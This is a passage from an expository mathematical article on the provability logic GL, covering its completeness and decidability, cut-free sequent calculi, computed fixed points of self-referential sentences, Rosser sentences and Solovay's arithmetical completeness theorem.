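- for every □C in w, both □C and C are in x, and
- x contains some □E whose negation is in w.

The first clause makes the relation transitive, and the second stops a world from being accessible from itself.

It remains to show, by induction on subformulas, that each subformula of A is true at exactly the worlds that contain it. The only hard case is a world w that contains ¬□B, where we need to find a world accessible from w that contains ¬B. Let X consist of ¬B, □B, and both C and □C for every □C in w. If X is consistent, it extends to a world, and that world is accessible from w because it contains □B while w contains ¬□B.

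Suppose that X is inconsistent. Then GL proves that the formulas C and □C together imply □B → B. By necessitation and distribution, the formulas □C and □□C together imply □(□B → B). Each □C implies □□C, so the formulas □C alone imply □(□B → B), which implies □B by Löb's axiom. So GL proves that the formulas □C in w imply □B. But w also contains ¬□B, so w would be inconsistent.

Since GL does not prove A, the set {¬A} is consistent, so it extends to a world where A is false. We turn the model into a tree by taking the finite chains that start at this world as the new worlds. Each chain is accessible from its shorter initial segments. A formula is true at a chain exactly when it is true at the chain's last world.

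This proof needs little beyond finite combinatorics. *Completeness theorems for modal logic in second-order arithmetic* (2025) carries out a similar construction in RCA₀, a weak theory that corresponds roughly to mathematics with computable sets. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had to derive about 120 lemmas within GL and its propositional part, most of them standard facts that textbooks leave to the reader. HOL Light's automatic tools found some of these derivations but failed to find others, even where the missing step was obvious to a person.

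### Infinite sets of premises

For many modal logics, completeness extends to infinite sets of premises. If A is true wherever all the premises are true, then A is derivable from them. For GL this is false. Consider the premises

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

If the premises are all true at w, then p₀ is true at some world accessible from w. ◇p₁ is also true at that world, so p₁ is true at a further world. By transitivity, this further world is also accessible from w, so ◇p₂ is true there, and continuing in this way gives an infinite ascending chain. A frame for GL has no such chain, so the premises are never all true at the same world, and ⊥ is vacuously true at every world where all of them are true.

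But GL cannot derive ⊥ from them. A derivation uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of them are true together at the first world of a long enough finite chain, where p₀ is true only at the second world, p₁ only at the third, and so on.

The usual completeness proof for modal logics takes all maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds. Maggesi and Perini Brogi explain that this proof does not work for GL because some of these sets, such as any that contains all the premises above, cannot be true at any world of a suitable model. Restricting the formulas to subformulas of A avoids the problem because every world is then a finite set.

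### Deciding whether a formula is a theorem

The completeness proof already yields an algorithm. If A has n subformulas and is not a theorem, it has a countermodel with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so one could check every model up to that size. That would be hopelessly slow. A better method is to try to build a tree with A false at its root, one branch at a time:

1. Break up the connectives at the current world until only letters and boxed formulas remain. If this leaves alternatives, try each of them.
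2. For each □B that is false at the current world, add a new world accessible from it where B is false and □B is true. Also make C and □C true there for every □C that is true at the current world.
3. Give up on an alternative if it makes ⊥ true or makes some formula both true and false.

Step 2 may assume □B at the new world because that world can be chosen to have the lowest rank among the accessible worlds where B is false. B is then true at every world accessible from it. Assuming □B also limits the depth of the tree, since each step makes true a boxed subformula that was false before, and true boxed formulas remain true further along the branch.

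The search for a countermodel to □□⊥ → □⊥ starts at a root w where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. Because □⊥ is false at w, we add a new world x, accessible from w, where □⊥ is true. No boxed formula is false at x, so the search ends with the chain w R x, which is a countermodel. At w, T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, like the theory U = T + ¬Con(T).

For □p ∨ □¬p, both disjuncts must be false at the root. The false □p calls for a world where p is false, and the false □¬p calls for another where p is true. Both are dead ends, so the result is a tree with three worlds:

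| World | Accessible worlds | p | □p | □¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root r | x and y | either | false | false |
| x | none | false | true | true |
| y | none | true | true | true |

At the root, p is neither provable nor refutable. A chain of two worlds cannot be a countermodel, because only one world is accessible from the root, and either p or ¬p is true there.

By contrast, the search for a countermodel to □◇p → □⊥ fails. With □◇p true and □⊥ false at the root, the next world must make both □⊥ and ◇p true. Since ◇p is ¬□¬p, □¬p is false at that world, which requires a third world. But □⊥ is true at the second world, so ⊥ would have to be true at the third, which is impossible. There were no alternatives to try, so the formula is a theorem.

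The search may visit exponentially many worlds, but it needs to store only the current branch. The length of a branch is at most one more than the number of boxed subformulas, so the memory required is polynomial in the length of the formula, and the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time procedure for GL would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, which many complexity theorists think impossible. The corresponding problems for S4 and for K, the basic modal logic without Löb's axiom, are also PSPACE-complete.

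Formulas without letters are much easier to decide. Their truth at a world depends only on its rank, because a world of rank n leads to worlds of every lower rank and no others. If the boxes in such a formula are nested at most d deep, its truth value is the same at every rank from d onwards. Checking ranks 0 to d along a single chain therefore decides the formula in polynomial time.

### The cut-free sequent calculus

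A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, then at least one in Δ is. In the sequent calculus for GL, the rule for the box leads from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A to □Γ ⇒ □A, where □Γ is Γ with a box in front of each formula. Applied backward, from conclusion to premise, this rule is step 2 of the search. The calculus does not need the cut rule, which allows a proof to use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion. A cut-free proof contains only subformulas of what it proves, so a backward search has finitely many sequents to consider. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) describe this search as a finite game between a verifier and a refuter. One player always has a winning strategy, which amounts to either a proof of the sequent or a finite tree that refutes it. Saitou and Noguchi also use the calculus to derive the fixed point theorem for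 GL.

Kripke models give an easy proof that cuts are unnecessary, because a failed cut-free search produces a countermodel, and a formula with a countermodel has no proof even with cuts. An explicit procedure for removing cuts from a given proof was harder to establish. Silvio Valentini published one in 1983, but other logicians claimed it had a gap, and several of them gave alternative proofs. Becker and Sierra Miranda report that a formalization eventually settled the dispute in Valentini's favour. *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents* (2025) gives another procedure, for sequents that can contain other sequents.

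Daniyar Shamkanov showed in 2014 that a proof system for GL does not need a special rule for Löb's axiom. His system starts from a sequent calculus for K4, the logic that has □A → □□A in place of Löb's axiom, and lets a branch of a proof end at a sequent that already occurs lower on the same branch. These circular proofs prove exactly the theorems of GL. The circularity is harmless because if the repeated sequent failed at one world, it would also have to fail at another world further along the accessibility relation, and so on without end, but frames for GL have no infinite ascending chains.

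## Self-referential sentences computed in GL

The Gödel sentence solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p, and Henkin's sentence solves p ↔ □p. The diagonal lemma guarantees that T has solutions to such equations, but the solutions it supplies are self-referential. In GL one can find solutions that are not. Suppose that every p in a modal formula A(p) lies inside a □. Then there is a formula B, which does not contain p and has no letters except those in A(p), such that

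GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B),

and any two such formulas are equivalent in GL. This is the fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. (*Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974.)

Smorynski (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, recalls that when he visited Amsterdam, de Jongh and Löb had already proved uniqueness. Smorynski soon found B for formulas with no letter except p. By the time he returned from his Christmas break, de Jongh had a proof for all formulas. Claudio Bernardi in Siena had also proved uniqueness, and the existence of B in the same special case as Smorynski.

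### Why p must be inside a box

The equation p ↔ ¬p is a modal counterpart of the Liar, "this sentence is false". It has no solution, because GL would be inconsistent if it proved B ↔ ¬B. Every formula solves the equation p ↔ p, so its solution is not unique.

Kripke models show why the box matters. An unboxed p on the right-hand side of p ↔ A(p) makes the truth value of p at a world depend on itself, whereas the truth value of □D(p) depends only on the accessible worlds, which all have lower rank. If every p in A(p) is boxed, one can therefore work out where p is true rank by rank, starting with the dead ends (rank 0), where all boxed formulas are true. Given the truth values of the other letters, exactly one valuation of p then makes p ↔ A(p) true at every world of a finite transitive irreflexive model.

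The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a solution to exist. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise* (2014) reports that Albert Visser proved a solution exists whenever every unboxed p is positive, which roughly means that it lies under an even number of negations. The solution may then not be unique. For example, both ⊥ and q solve p ↔ (p ∧ q).

### Uniqueness

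Suppose that GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B) and GL ⊢ C ↔ A(C), where every p in A(p) is boxed. The following proof shows that B and C are equivalent. Fitting (1995) gives a slightly stronger form of it in *A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints*.

1. GL ⊢ □(B ↔ C) → (A(B) ↔ A(C)). If B and C agree at all accessible worlds, exchanging them inside a box makes no difference.
2. GL ⊢ □(B ↔ C) → (B ↔ C), from line 1 and the two assumptions.
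3. GL ⊢ □(□(B ↔ C) → (B ↔ C)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. GL ⊢ □(B ↔ C), from line 3 by Löb's axiom.
5. GL ⊢ B ↔ C, from lines 2 and 4.

One can also argue directly about worlds. If B and C differed anywhere in a finite model, we could choose a world of lowest rank where they differ. They would agree at every world accessible from it, so A(B) and A(C) would have the same truth value at the chosen world. B and C would then have the same truth value there too, which is a contradiction.

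The proof also works in arithmetic. Let G and H be any arithmetical sentences with T ⊢ G ↔ A(G) and T ⊢ H ↔ A(H). Line 1 holds with any letters in place of B and C, so T proves □(G ↔ H) → (A(G) ↔ A(H)), and hence □(G ↔ H) → (G ↔ H). By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ G ↔ H.

### An algorithm for B

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a simple procedure that begins by writing A(p) as F(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)), where p appears only inside the k boxed parts.

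1. If k = 0, then p does not occur in A, and B is A itself.
2. Otherwise, for each i, replace □Dᵢ(p) in A(p) with ⊤. The result has only k − 1 boxed parts that contain p, so the same procedure gives its fixed point, Hᵢ.
3. B is F(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

For ¬□p there is one boxed part. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, so H₁ is ⊥ and B is ¬□⊥.

The formula □p → □¬p, informally "if I am provable, then so is my negation", has two boxed parts.

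- Replacing □p with ⊤ leaves □¬p. To solve this, replace □¬p with ⊤ and put the result, ⊤, back in for p. This gives □¬⊤, so H₁ is □⊥.
- Replacing □¬p with ⊤ leaves □p → ⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, so H₂ is ⊤.
- B is □H₁ → □¬H₂, which simplifies to □□⊥ → □⊥.

Fitting's program returns ◇◇⊤ ∨ □⊥ for this formula, which is the same thing. Working out p rank by rank confirms the answer:

| Rank of the world | □p | □¬p | p, which is □p → □¬p | □□⊥ → □⊥ |
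|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 or more | false | false | true | true |

When A(p) has no letter except p, building such a table is itself an algorithm. A boxed formula that is false at one rank is false at all higher ranks, and if no boxed part of A(p) changes truth value between one rank and the next, none changes later. With n boxes, the table therefore only needs to go up to rank n. We can then write a formula that is true at exactly the ranks where p is true, using formulas such as □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, which is true only at rank 1.

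### Why the algorithm works

This proof follows van Benthem, in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, who simplified a proof by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson. In any finite transitive irreflexive model, exactly one valuation of p makes p ↔ A(p) true everywhere. The main step is to show that, under this valuation, □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(p) have the same truth value at every world w.

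- Suppose that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. By transitivity it is also true at every world accessible from w. At all these worlds, putting ⊤ in its place changes nothing, so Hᵢ solves the original equation there. By uniqueness Hᵢ agrees with p, so □Dᵢ(p) is true at w.
- Suppose that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w. Among w and the worlds accessible from it, choose a world x of lowest rank where □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false. It is true at every world accessible from x, so Hᵢ agrees with p at those worlds, as before. Hence □Dᵢ(p) is false at x, and by transitivity it is false at w.

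So B, which is F(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)), has the same truth value as A(p), and therefore as p, at every world. Hence B ↔ A(B) is true at every world of every such model, and by the completeness of GL it is a theorem.

p has a unique valuation as long as there are no infinite chains, but finding a formula for it also depends on □A implying □□A. Van Benthem illustrates this with an example of de Jongh's. The worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the worlds accessible from each number are the smaller numbers, and □ is replaced with "at more than half of the accessible worlds". If p is true exactly where ¬p is true at more than half of the accessible worlds, then p is true at exactly the odd numbers, but no formula built with this operator defines the odd numbers.

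Another method derives B from uniqueness. Let S(p) be the formula (p ↔ A(p)) ∧ □(p ↔ A(p)), and let r be a new letter. A version of the uniqueness proof shows that GL ⊢ (S(p) ∧ p) → (S(r) → r). By Craig's interpolation theorem, which holds for GL, there is a formula B that follows from the left side, implies the right side and contains only letters that occur on both sides, so it contains neither p nor r. Putting p for r gives GL ⊢ S(p) → (p ↔ B), so B is the required formula. Sambin and Silvio Valentini thought that the calculations were too complex to carry out even in simple cases. Fitting's Prolog program uses a version of this method, and he found the program reasonably efficient if the formulas are not too complicated.

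### Some computed sentences

One equivalence is enough to check almost all the usual examples:

GL ⊢ □(□X → X) ↔ □X.

The left-to-right direction of □(□X → X) ↔ □X is Löb's axiom, and the converse holds because X implies □X → X. When X is ⊥, the equivalence becomes □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥.

| Informal reading | A(p) | B | Check that B ↔ A(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am not provable | ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | A(B) is ¬□¬□⊥; take X = ⊥ |
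| I am provable | □p | ⊤ | A(B) is □⊤, a theorem by necessitation |
| My negation is provable | □¬p | □⊥ | A(B) is □¬□⊥; take X = ⊥ |
| If I am provable, then q | □p → q | □q → q | A(B) is □(□q → q) → q; take X = q |
| It is provable that I imply q | □(p → q) | □q | A(B) is □(□q → q); take X = q |
| I am not provable from q | ¬□(q → p) | ◇q | A(B) is ¬□(q → ◇q), or ¬□(□¬q → ¬q); take X = ¬q |

The last example, from Arbital, gives the Gödel sentence of T + q. Its solution, ◇q, is the consistency statement of T + q.

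### What this means for arithmetic

By uniqueness, every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent in T to Con(T). *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) calls the consistency statement "the explicit form of the Gödel sentence". The check in the table, read from left to right, is the formalized second incompleteness theorem, which states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). In the abstract of a 1979 paper listed on PhilArchive, Smorynski describes the proof of the second theorem as essentially a proof that the Gödel sentence is unique and explicitly definable.

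Similarly, every sentence equivalent to the provability of its own negation is also equivalent to ¬Con(T). The rows for "I am provable" and "if I am provable, then q" give the earlier results about Henkin's sentence and the sentence used in Löb's proof.

The method also covers sentences that refer to one another. One solves the equations one at a time and substitutes each solution into the rest. Suppose the front of a card reads "the sentence on the back is provable" and the back reads "the sentence on the front is not provable". With "true" in place of "provable", this is a well-known paradox. Here the equations are p ↔ □r and r ↔ ¬□p. Substituting for r gives p ↔ □¬□p, whose solution is □¬□⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. The front is therefore equivalent to ¬Con(T), and the back to ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of T + Con(T). If T is Σ1-sound, the front is false and the back is true.

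In this sense one can eliminate self-reference from any sentence that GL can describe. The diagonal lemma is still needed to prove the formalized version of Löb's theorem in T, but once that theorem is an axiom, one can calculate the remaining fixed points. This does not always work if the modal language has quantifiers. *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) reports that Franco Montagna showed that the fixed-point theorem fails for QGL, the natural extension of GL to predicate logic.

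### Rosser sentences

A Rosser sentence R is equivalent in T to the statement that if R has a proof, then ¬R has a smaller one. Without the word "smaller", this would be the example □p → □¬p, and R would be equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. That calculation does not apply to R because GL cannot express the comparison of proof sizes.

The theory U = T + ¬Con(T) shows that no letterless formula of GL can replace R. U proves its own inconsistency statement, so it proves every sentence of the form □A, where □ now means provability in U. It therefore proves or refutes every sentence built from ⊥, □ and the connectives. But U is consistent, so it neither proves nor refutes its own Rosser sentences.

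The row for "I am not provable" also fails if □ stands for a Rosser provability predicate. In that case T proves ¬□⊥ but does not prove the solutions of p ↔ ¬□p, which are Rosser sentences.

David Guaspari and Robert Solovay added formulas for "A has a smaller proof than B" to the modal language to discuss Rosser sentences, as Sasaki and Ohama (2003) explain in *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay*. In 1979, Guaspari and Solovay proved that all Rosser sentences of T are equivalent in T for some proof predicates but not for others, even though the corresponding provability predicates satisfy D1 to D3.

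*On Rosser sentences and proof predicates* (Blanck, 2006) gives constructions of both kinds. They start from the usual order of proofs and keep a list of the sentences that T has proved to be Rosser sentences for the new order. This definition is circular, but a fixed-point construction resolves the circularity. As long as no sentence on the list is found to be provable or refutable, the order stays the same. If a listed sentence is found to be either, then T is inconsistent and every sentence has a proof, so we can rearrange the remaining proofs without changing which sentences are provable.

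- To make all Rosser sentences equivalent, treat them alike. If the sentence that triggered the change was proved, put a proof of each Rosser sentence before any proof of its negation, which makes them all false. If it was refuted, do the opposite, which makes them all true.
- To make two of them inequivalent, put a proof of one before any proof of its negation, and do the opposite for the other. The two sentences then have different truth values in any model of T + ¬Con(T), so T does not prove them equivalent.

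As with the Rosser predicates described earlier, the rearrangement affects only proofs with non-standard codes, and T proves that the old and new provability predicates apply to the same sentences.

The result does not settle the question for the proof predicates that logicians use. Solovay (2003), in *Rosser sentences*, wrote that he did not know the answer for the syntax and numbering in Stephen Kleene's textbook or in Joseph Shoenfield's, or even whether the two had the same answer. In 2006, Blanck still described the problem as open for the usual predicate.

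Kurahashi and Visser (2025), in *Extensional Independence*, found a limit that holds for every choice of predicate. Rosser's method assigns to each sentence A a sentence ρ(A) that PA + A neither proves nor refutes, if PA + A is consistent. Joel Hamkins asked whether some formula ρ of a particularly simple form could do this and also give equivalent results for equivalent sentences. Con(PA + A) gives equivalent results, but PA + A may refute it.

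Kurahashi and Visser use two fixed points, A₀ ↔ ρ(A₀) and A₁ ↔ ¬ρ(A₁), to prove that no formula ρ has both properties. PA + A₀ proves ρ(A₀) and PA + A₁ refutes ρ(A₁), so both theories must be inconsistent. PA therefore refutes both A₀ and A₁, which makes them equivalent. But by the fixed points PA refutes ρ(A₀) and proves ρ(A₁), so ρ(A₀) and ρ(A₁) are not equivalent. The counterexample uses only refutable sentences, so it does not apply if equivalent results are required only when PA + A is consistent. For that case, Kurahashi and Visser construct a suitable ρ from a Rosser predicate by Guaspari and Solovay's method.

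## Solovay's first theorem on what arithmetic proves about provability

GL cannot express comparisons between the sizes of proofs, so it cannot describe Rosser sentences. In 1976, Robert Solovay used such comparisons to prove that GL is nevertheless complete for arithmetic. This means that if PA proves a general law of provability that can be stated with □ and the connectives, the law is a theorem of GL.

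The exact statement uses realizations. Recall that a realization * assigns an arithmetical sentence p* to each letter p and reads □ as Prov. We write A* for the sentence that a formula A becomes in this way. The same formula can have provable and unprovable realizations. For example, T proves (□p → p)* if p* is 0 = 0, but not if p* is 0 = 1. Solovay's first theorem concerns formulas whose realizations are all provable:

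GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ A* for every realization *.

The left-to-right direction, arithmetical soundness, is the easy one. As we have seen, it follows from D1, D2 and the formalized Löb's theorem.

For the other direction, suppose that GL does not prove A. We need a realization for which PA does not prove A*. The argument works for any Σ1-sound T. This version follows Japaridze and de Jongh's *The Logic of Provability* (1998).

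### A function that moves through a tree

Lecture notes also called *The Logic of Provability* compare Solovay's strategy to finding a propositional formula with a given truth table. One writes a sentence describing each line of the table and joins the sentences for the lines marked "true" with "or". Solovay similarly finds a sentence Sᵢ for each world i of a Kripke model and lets p* be the disjunction of the Sᵢ for the worlds where p is true. The Sᵢ must also reflect the accessibility relation, so they have to imply facts about one another's provability.

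Since GL is complete for finite transitive irreflexive trees, there is a tree with A false at its root. Number its worlds 1, 2, …, n, with 1 as the root, and add a new world 0 from which all the others are accessible. A world is "above" i if it is accessible from i, so 0 is at the bottom. The function h takes a number x to a world:

- h(0) = 0.
- If x codes a T-proof of ¬Sⱼ for some world j above h(x), then h(x + 1) = j.
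- Otherwise h(x + 1) = h(x).

Here Sⱼ is the sentence "h ends at j", meaning that h equals j from some point on. So h moves to a world exactly when a proof appears that h will not end there. It can never go back, because every move is upwards.

This definition looks circular, since h depends on proofs of the sentences ¬Sⱼ, and those sentences are about h. The lecture notes remove the circularity by first defining a function f(x, z) with an extra argument z, which can be the code of any formula φ(v) with one free variable. The function f(x, z) starts at 0 and moves to j when x codes a proof of φ(j̄). A program can compute f, and its definition does not mention any Sⱼ. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable then gives a formula σ(v) such that T proves, for all v,

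σ(v) ↔ "f(x, ⌜¬σ⌝) ends at v as x increases".

Let Sⱼ be σ(j̄) and let h(x) be f(x, ⌜¬σ⌝). Then h has the properties in the definition above. Japaridze and de Jongh instead use the recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code.

### Four facts about h

The proof needs four facts:

- **L1:** T proves that exactly one of S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ holds.
- **L2:** If j is above i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → ◇Sⱼ.
- **L3:** If i is not 0, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → □(h ends above i). For a dead end i, this means T ⊢ Sᵢ → □⊥.
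- **L4:** S₀ is true.

*L1.* The function h cannot end at two different worlds. The proof in T that h ends somewhere starts at the dead ends and works down the tree. If h reaches a dead end, it stays there. Suppose T proves, for each world j above i, that if h reaches j, it ends at j or above j. Then T also proves that if h reaches i, it ends at i or above i, because h either stays at i forever or moves to one of these worlds. Since h starts at 0, it must end at some world.

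*L2.* Work in T, and suppose that h ends at i and that ¬Sⱼ is provable. Adding superfluous lines makes a proof as long as we like, so some proof of ¬Sⱼ has a code x greater than the point from which h stays at i. Then h(x + 1) = j. This contradicts h staying at i, because no world is above itself and so j ≠ i.

*L3.* Work in T, and suppose that h ends at i, where i is not 0. The sentence "h reaches i" is Σ1, so formalized Σ1-completeness makes it provable. The argument for L1 can also be formalized in T, so it is provable that h ends at i or above i. Since h can only have moved to i because ¬Sᵢ has a proof, it is provable that h ends above i.

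*L4.* Suppose that h ends at some i other than 0. As before, T proves that h reaches i, that it ends at i or above, and that it does not end at i. So T proves that h reaches a world above i. This is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true because T is Σ1-sound. But h ends at i and never reaches a world above it. (If i is a dead end, T has proved a contradiction.)

By L4, h(x) = 0 for every number x, so h never moves. T proves each instance of this but not the generalisation. Since S₀ is true, the argument for L2 shows that T refutes none of S₁, …, Sₙ, but a proof of the generalisation would give a proof of S₀, which refutes them all. In a non-standard model of T, h can move at a non-standard x and end at any of the worlds.

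### From truth at a world to provability in T

As planned, let p* be the disjunction of the sentences Sᵢ for those worlds i from 1 to n where p is true. (If p is true at none of them, p* is ⊥.) The aim is to show, for every formula B and every world i from 1 to n:

- if B is true at i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → B*
- if B is false at i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬B*

The proof is by induction on the length of B. If B is a letter that is true at i, then Sᵢ is one of the disjuncts of B*. If the letter is false at i, then by L1 Sᵢ excludes every disjunct. The connectives cause no difficulty, which leaves formulas of the form □C.

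Suppose □C is true at i. Then C is true at every world j above i, so T ⊢ Sⱼ → C* for each such j. T therefore proves that if h ends above i, then C* holds. By D1 and D2, T ⊢ □(h ends above i) → □C*, and L3 gives T ⊢ Sᵢ → □C*.

Suppose instead that □C is false at i. Then C is false at some world j above i, so T ⊢ Sⱼ → ¬C*, and hence T ⊢ C* → ¬Sⱼ. By D1 and D2, T ⊢ □C* → □¬Sⱼ. But Sᵢ implies ¬□¬Sⱼ by L2, so T ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□C*.

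Since A is false at world 1, T ⊢ S₁ → ¬A*. If T proved A*, it would therefore refute S₁, but we have seen that it does not. So T does not prove A*, which completes the proof of Solovay's theorem. Saitou and Noguchi finished a Lean version of the proof in April 2025.

World 0 is necessary because L3 does not hold for the world where h starts. The function starts at 0 without any proof that it will not end there. If h started at world 1, L3 would not apply to the root, and the argument for true formulas □C would fail there.

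### The sentence that refutes □p ∨ □¬p

The formula □p ∨ □¬p is false at the root of the three-world tree from the discussion of GL. Number the root 1 and the dead ends 2 and 3, let p be true only at 3, and add world 0:

| World | Worlds above it | p | h moves on finding a proof of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | not needed | ¬S₁, ¬S₂ or ¬S₃ |
| 1 | 2, 3 | false | ¬S₂ or ¬S₃ |
| 2 | none | false | never moves |
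| 3 | none | true | never moves |

As p is true only at world 3, p* is S₃. When the first proof of ¬S₂ or ¬S₃ appears, h is at 0 or 1. In either case it moves to the corresponding dead end and stays there. T therefore proves that

S₃ ↔ some proof of ¬S₃ comes before every proof of ¬S₂,

and the same with 2 and 3 exchanged. S₂ and S₃ are thus a pair of sentences much like Rosser's.

The four facts also determine when h ends at each world. If T is inconsistent, ¬S₂ and ¬S₃ both have proofs, so h ends at 2 or 3. Conversely, S₂ and S₃ each imply □⊥ by L3. S₁ implies that T is consistent, by L2, and also that S₂ ∨ S₃ is provable, by L3. S₀ implies that S₁ is consistent with T, and so that Con(T) is too. These cases exclude one another, so T proves each row of this table as an equivalence:

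| h ends at | if and only if |
|---|---|
| 0 | T + Con(T) is consistent |
| 1 | T is consistent but proves ¬Con(T) |
| 2 | T is inconsistent, and ¬S₂ has a smaller proof than ¬S₃ |
| 3 | T is inconsistent, and ¬S₃ has a smaller proof than ¬S₂ |

T does not prove □S₃ ∨ □¬S₃. To show this, we argue in T and assume S₁. By L2, neither ¬S₂ nor ¬S₃ is provable. S₃ is not provable either, since it implies ¬S₂. So T ⊢ S₁ → ¬(□S₃ ∨ □¬S₃). If T proved □S₃ ∨ □¬S₃, it would also prove ¬S₁, but it does not.

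S₃ is therefore independent of T. If T proved S₃ or ¬S₃, then by D1 it would also prove □S₃ or □¬S₃, and hence □S₃ ∨ □¬S₃ (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument for sentences obtained in the same way). S₃ is a false Σ1 sentence, because h stays at 0, but T cannot refute it.

Con(T) would also have served as p*. In that case □p ∨ □¬p becomes equivalent to □□⊥, which a Σ1-sound T does not prove. But S₃ has a property that Con(T) lacks. L2 applies at both world 0 and world 1, which are the cases where T is consistent, so

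T ⊢ Con(T) → (¬□S₃ ∧ ¬□¬S₃).

T itself proves that if T is consistent, then S₃ is independent of T. For Con(T), it proves only that a consistent T does not prove Con(T). It cannot rule out the case where h ends at world 1, in which T is consistent but proves ¬Con(T).

### Sentences without self-reference

Solovay's proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct h. *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov 2017) gives explicit sentences that serve the same purpose. According to Pakhomov, no earlier proof had avoided Solovay's central idea. Giovanni Sambin had offered Solovay's theorem as an example when J. Shipman asked on a mailing list for important theorems with essentially only one proof.

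Pakhomov illustrates the method with the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)), which means that if two sentences are each consistent with PA, then so is their conjunction. GL does not prove it. His realization uses the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, …, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the previous one. Let log*(x) be the number of members of the sequence that are at most x. Then

- v* is "0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and log* of the smallest one is even"
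- u* is "0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and log* of the smallest one is odd"

Like S₂ and S₃, these sentences exclude each other, and their disjunction is equivalent to ¬Con(PA). Each is consistent with PA, but their conjunction is not, so PA does not prove this realization of the formula.

Pakhomov shows that each is consistent by altering non-standard models. He starts with a non-standard model of PA and a non-standard number m in it. A theorem about such models gives another model that is the same up to m but contains a proof of 0 = 1, the smallest of which is beyond m. The code of this smallest proof, written in binary, has a length between m² and 2^m. Because log* grows so slowly, m can be chosen so that log* of every code with a length in this range has the required parity.

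The realization contains no fixed points, but the proof that it works still relies on self-reference, because it uses the second incompleteness theorem and Pavel Pudlák's results about models, which he proved with the diagonal lemma.

### Weaker and stronger theories

Solovay's proof needs much less than PA. In *On the proof of Solovay's theorem*, de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna (1991) extended the result to theories that contain IΔ0+EXP, which has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers, plus an axiom that 2^x exists for every x. Pakhomov describes their proof as using the diagonal lemma to construct individual sentences in place of the function h.

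Becker and Sierra Miranda also work over IΔ0+EXP but avoid the function h. They apply the diagonal lemma to all the worlds at once and obtain sentences with T ⊢ Sᵢ ↔ Pᵢ ∧ Cᵢ. Cᵢ is the statement that Sⱼ is consistent with T for every j immediately above i. Pᵢ replaces "h reaches i". P₀ is true, and if k is the world immediately below i, Pᵢ is the statement that Pₖ holds and ¬Sᵢ has a smaller proof than ¬Sⱼ for every other world j immediately above k.

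This version makes the arithmetical requirements easy to see:

- D1 and D2 hold.
- T proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S.
- Each number codes a proof of at most one sentence, so two sentences cannot tie for the smallest proof.
- If any of finitely many sentences has a proof, T can show that one of them has the smallest. This takes only induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers.

Becker and Sierra Miranda also replace the Kripke model with the finite tree of sequents given by a winning strategy for the refuter in their search game. They construct a sentence for each sequent where the verifier is to move. They use only the steps from each such sequent to the next, so the relation they embed in arithmetic need not be transitive. Treated as a Kripke model, the tree may not satisfy every theorem of GL, but it satisfies enough instances of the axioms to refute A.

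If T is weaker than IΔ0+EXP, it may not prove S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S, and the argument for L3 may then fail. T can, however, be arbitrarily strong. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) gives the condition that T is Σ1-sound and interprets elementary arithmetic, another name for IΔ0+EXP. The set theory ZF interprets elementary arithmetic, so if ZF is Σ1-sound, its provability logic is also GL.

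The proof still works if Σ1-soundness is replaced by the weaker assumption that T proves none of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Suppose T refutes S₁. By D1, T ⊢ □¬S₁, so T refutes S₀ by L2. But if h ends at any world other than 0, then by the induction on formulas above, ⊥ with some fixed number of boxes in front of it holds. T would therefore prove one of the formulas in the list. Hence T does not refute S₁, and the rest of the proof is the same. If T does prove one of these formulas, the theorem is false for T, because GL proves none of them. For example, U = T + ¬Con(T) proves □⊥ when □ means provability in U.

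### One realization for all formulas

In Solovay's proof, the realization depends on A. The realization that refutes □p ∨ □¬p does not refute every other formula unprovable in GL. For example, GL does not prove p → □⊥, but T proves its realization, S₃ → □⊥.

According to Japaridze and de Jongh, Franco Montagna, Albert Visser, Sergei Artemov, George Boolos and Arnon Avron, in publications between 1979 and 1984, proved a uniform version of the theorem. It provides a single realization * such that, for every modal formula A,

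GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ A*.

*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states Solovay's first theorem for every Σ1-sound theory that extends IΣ1. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet completed a Lean proof of this version.

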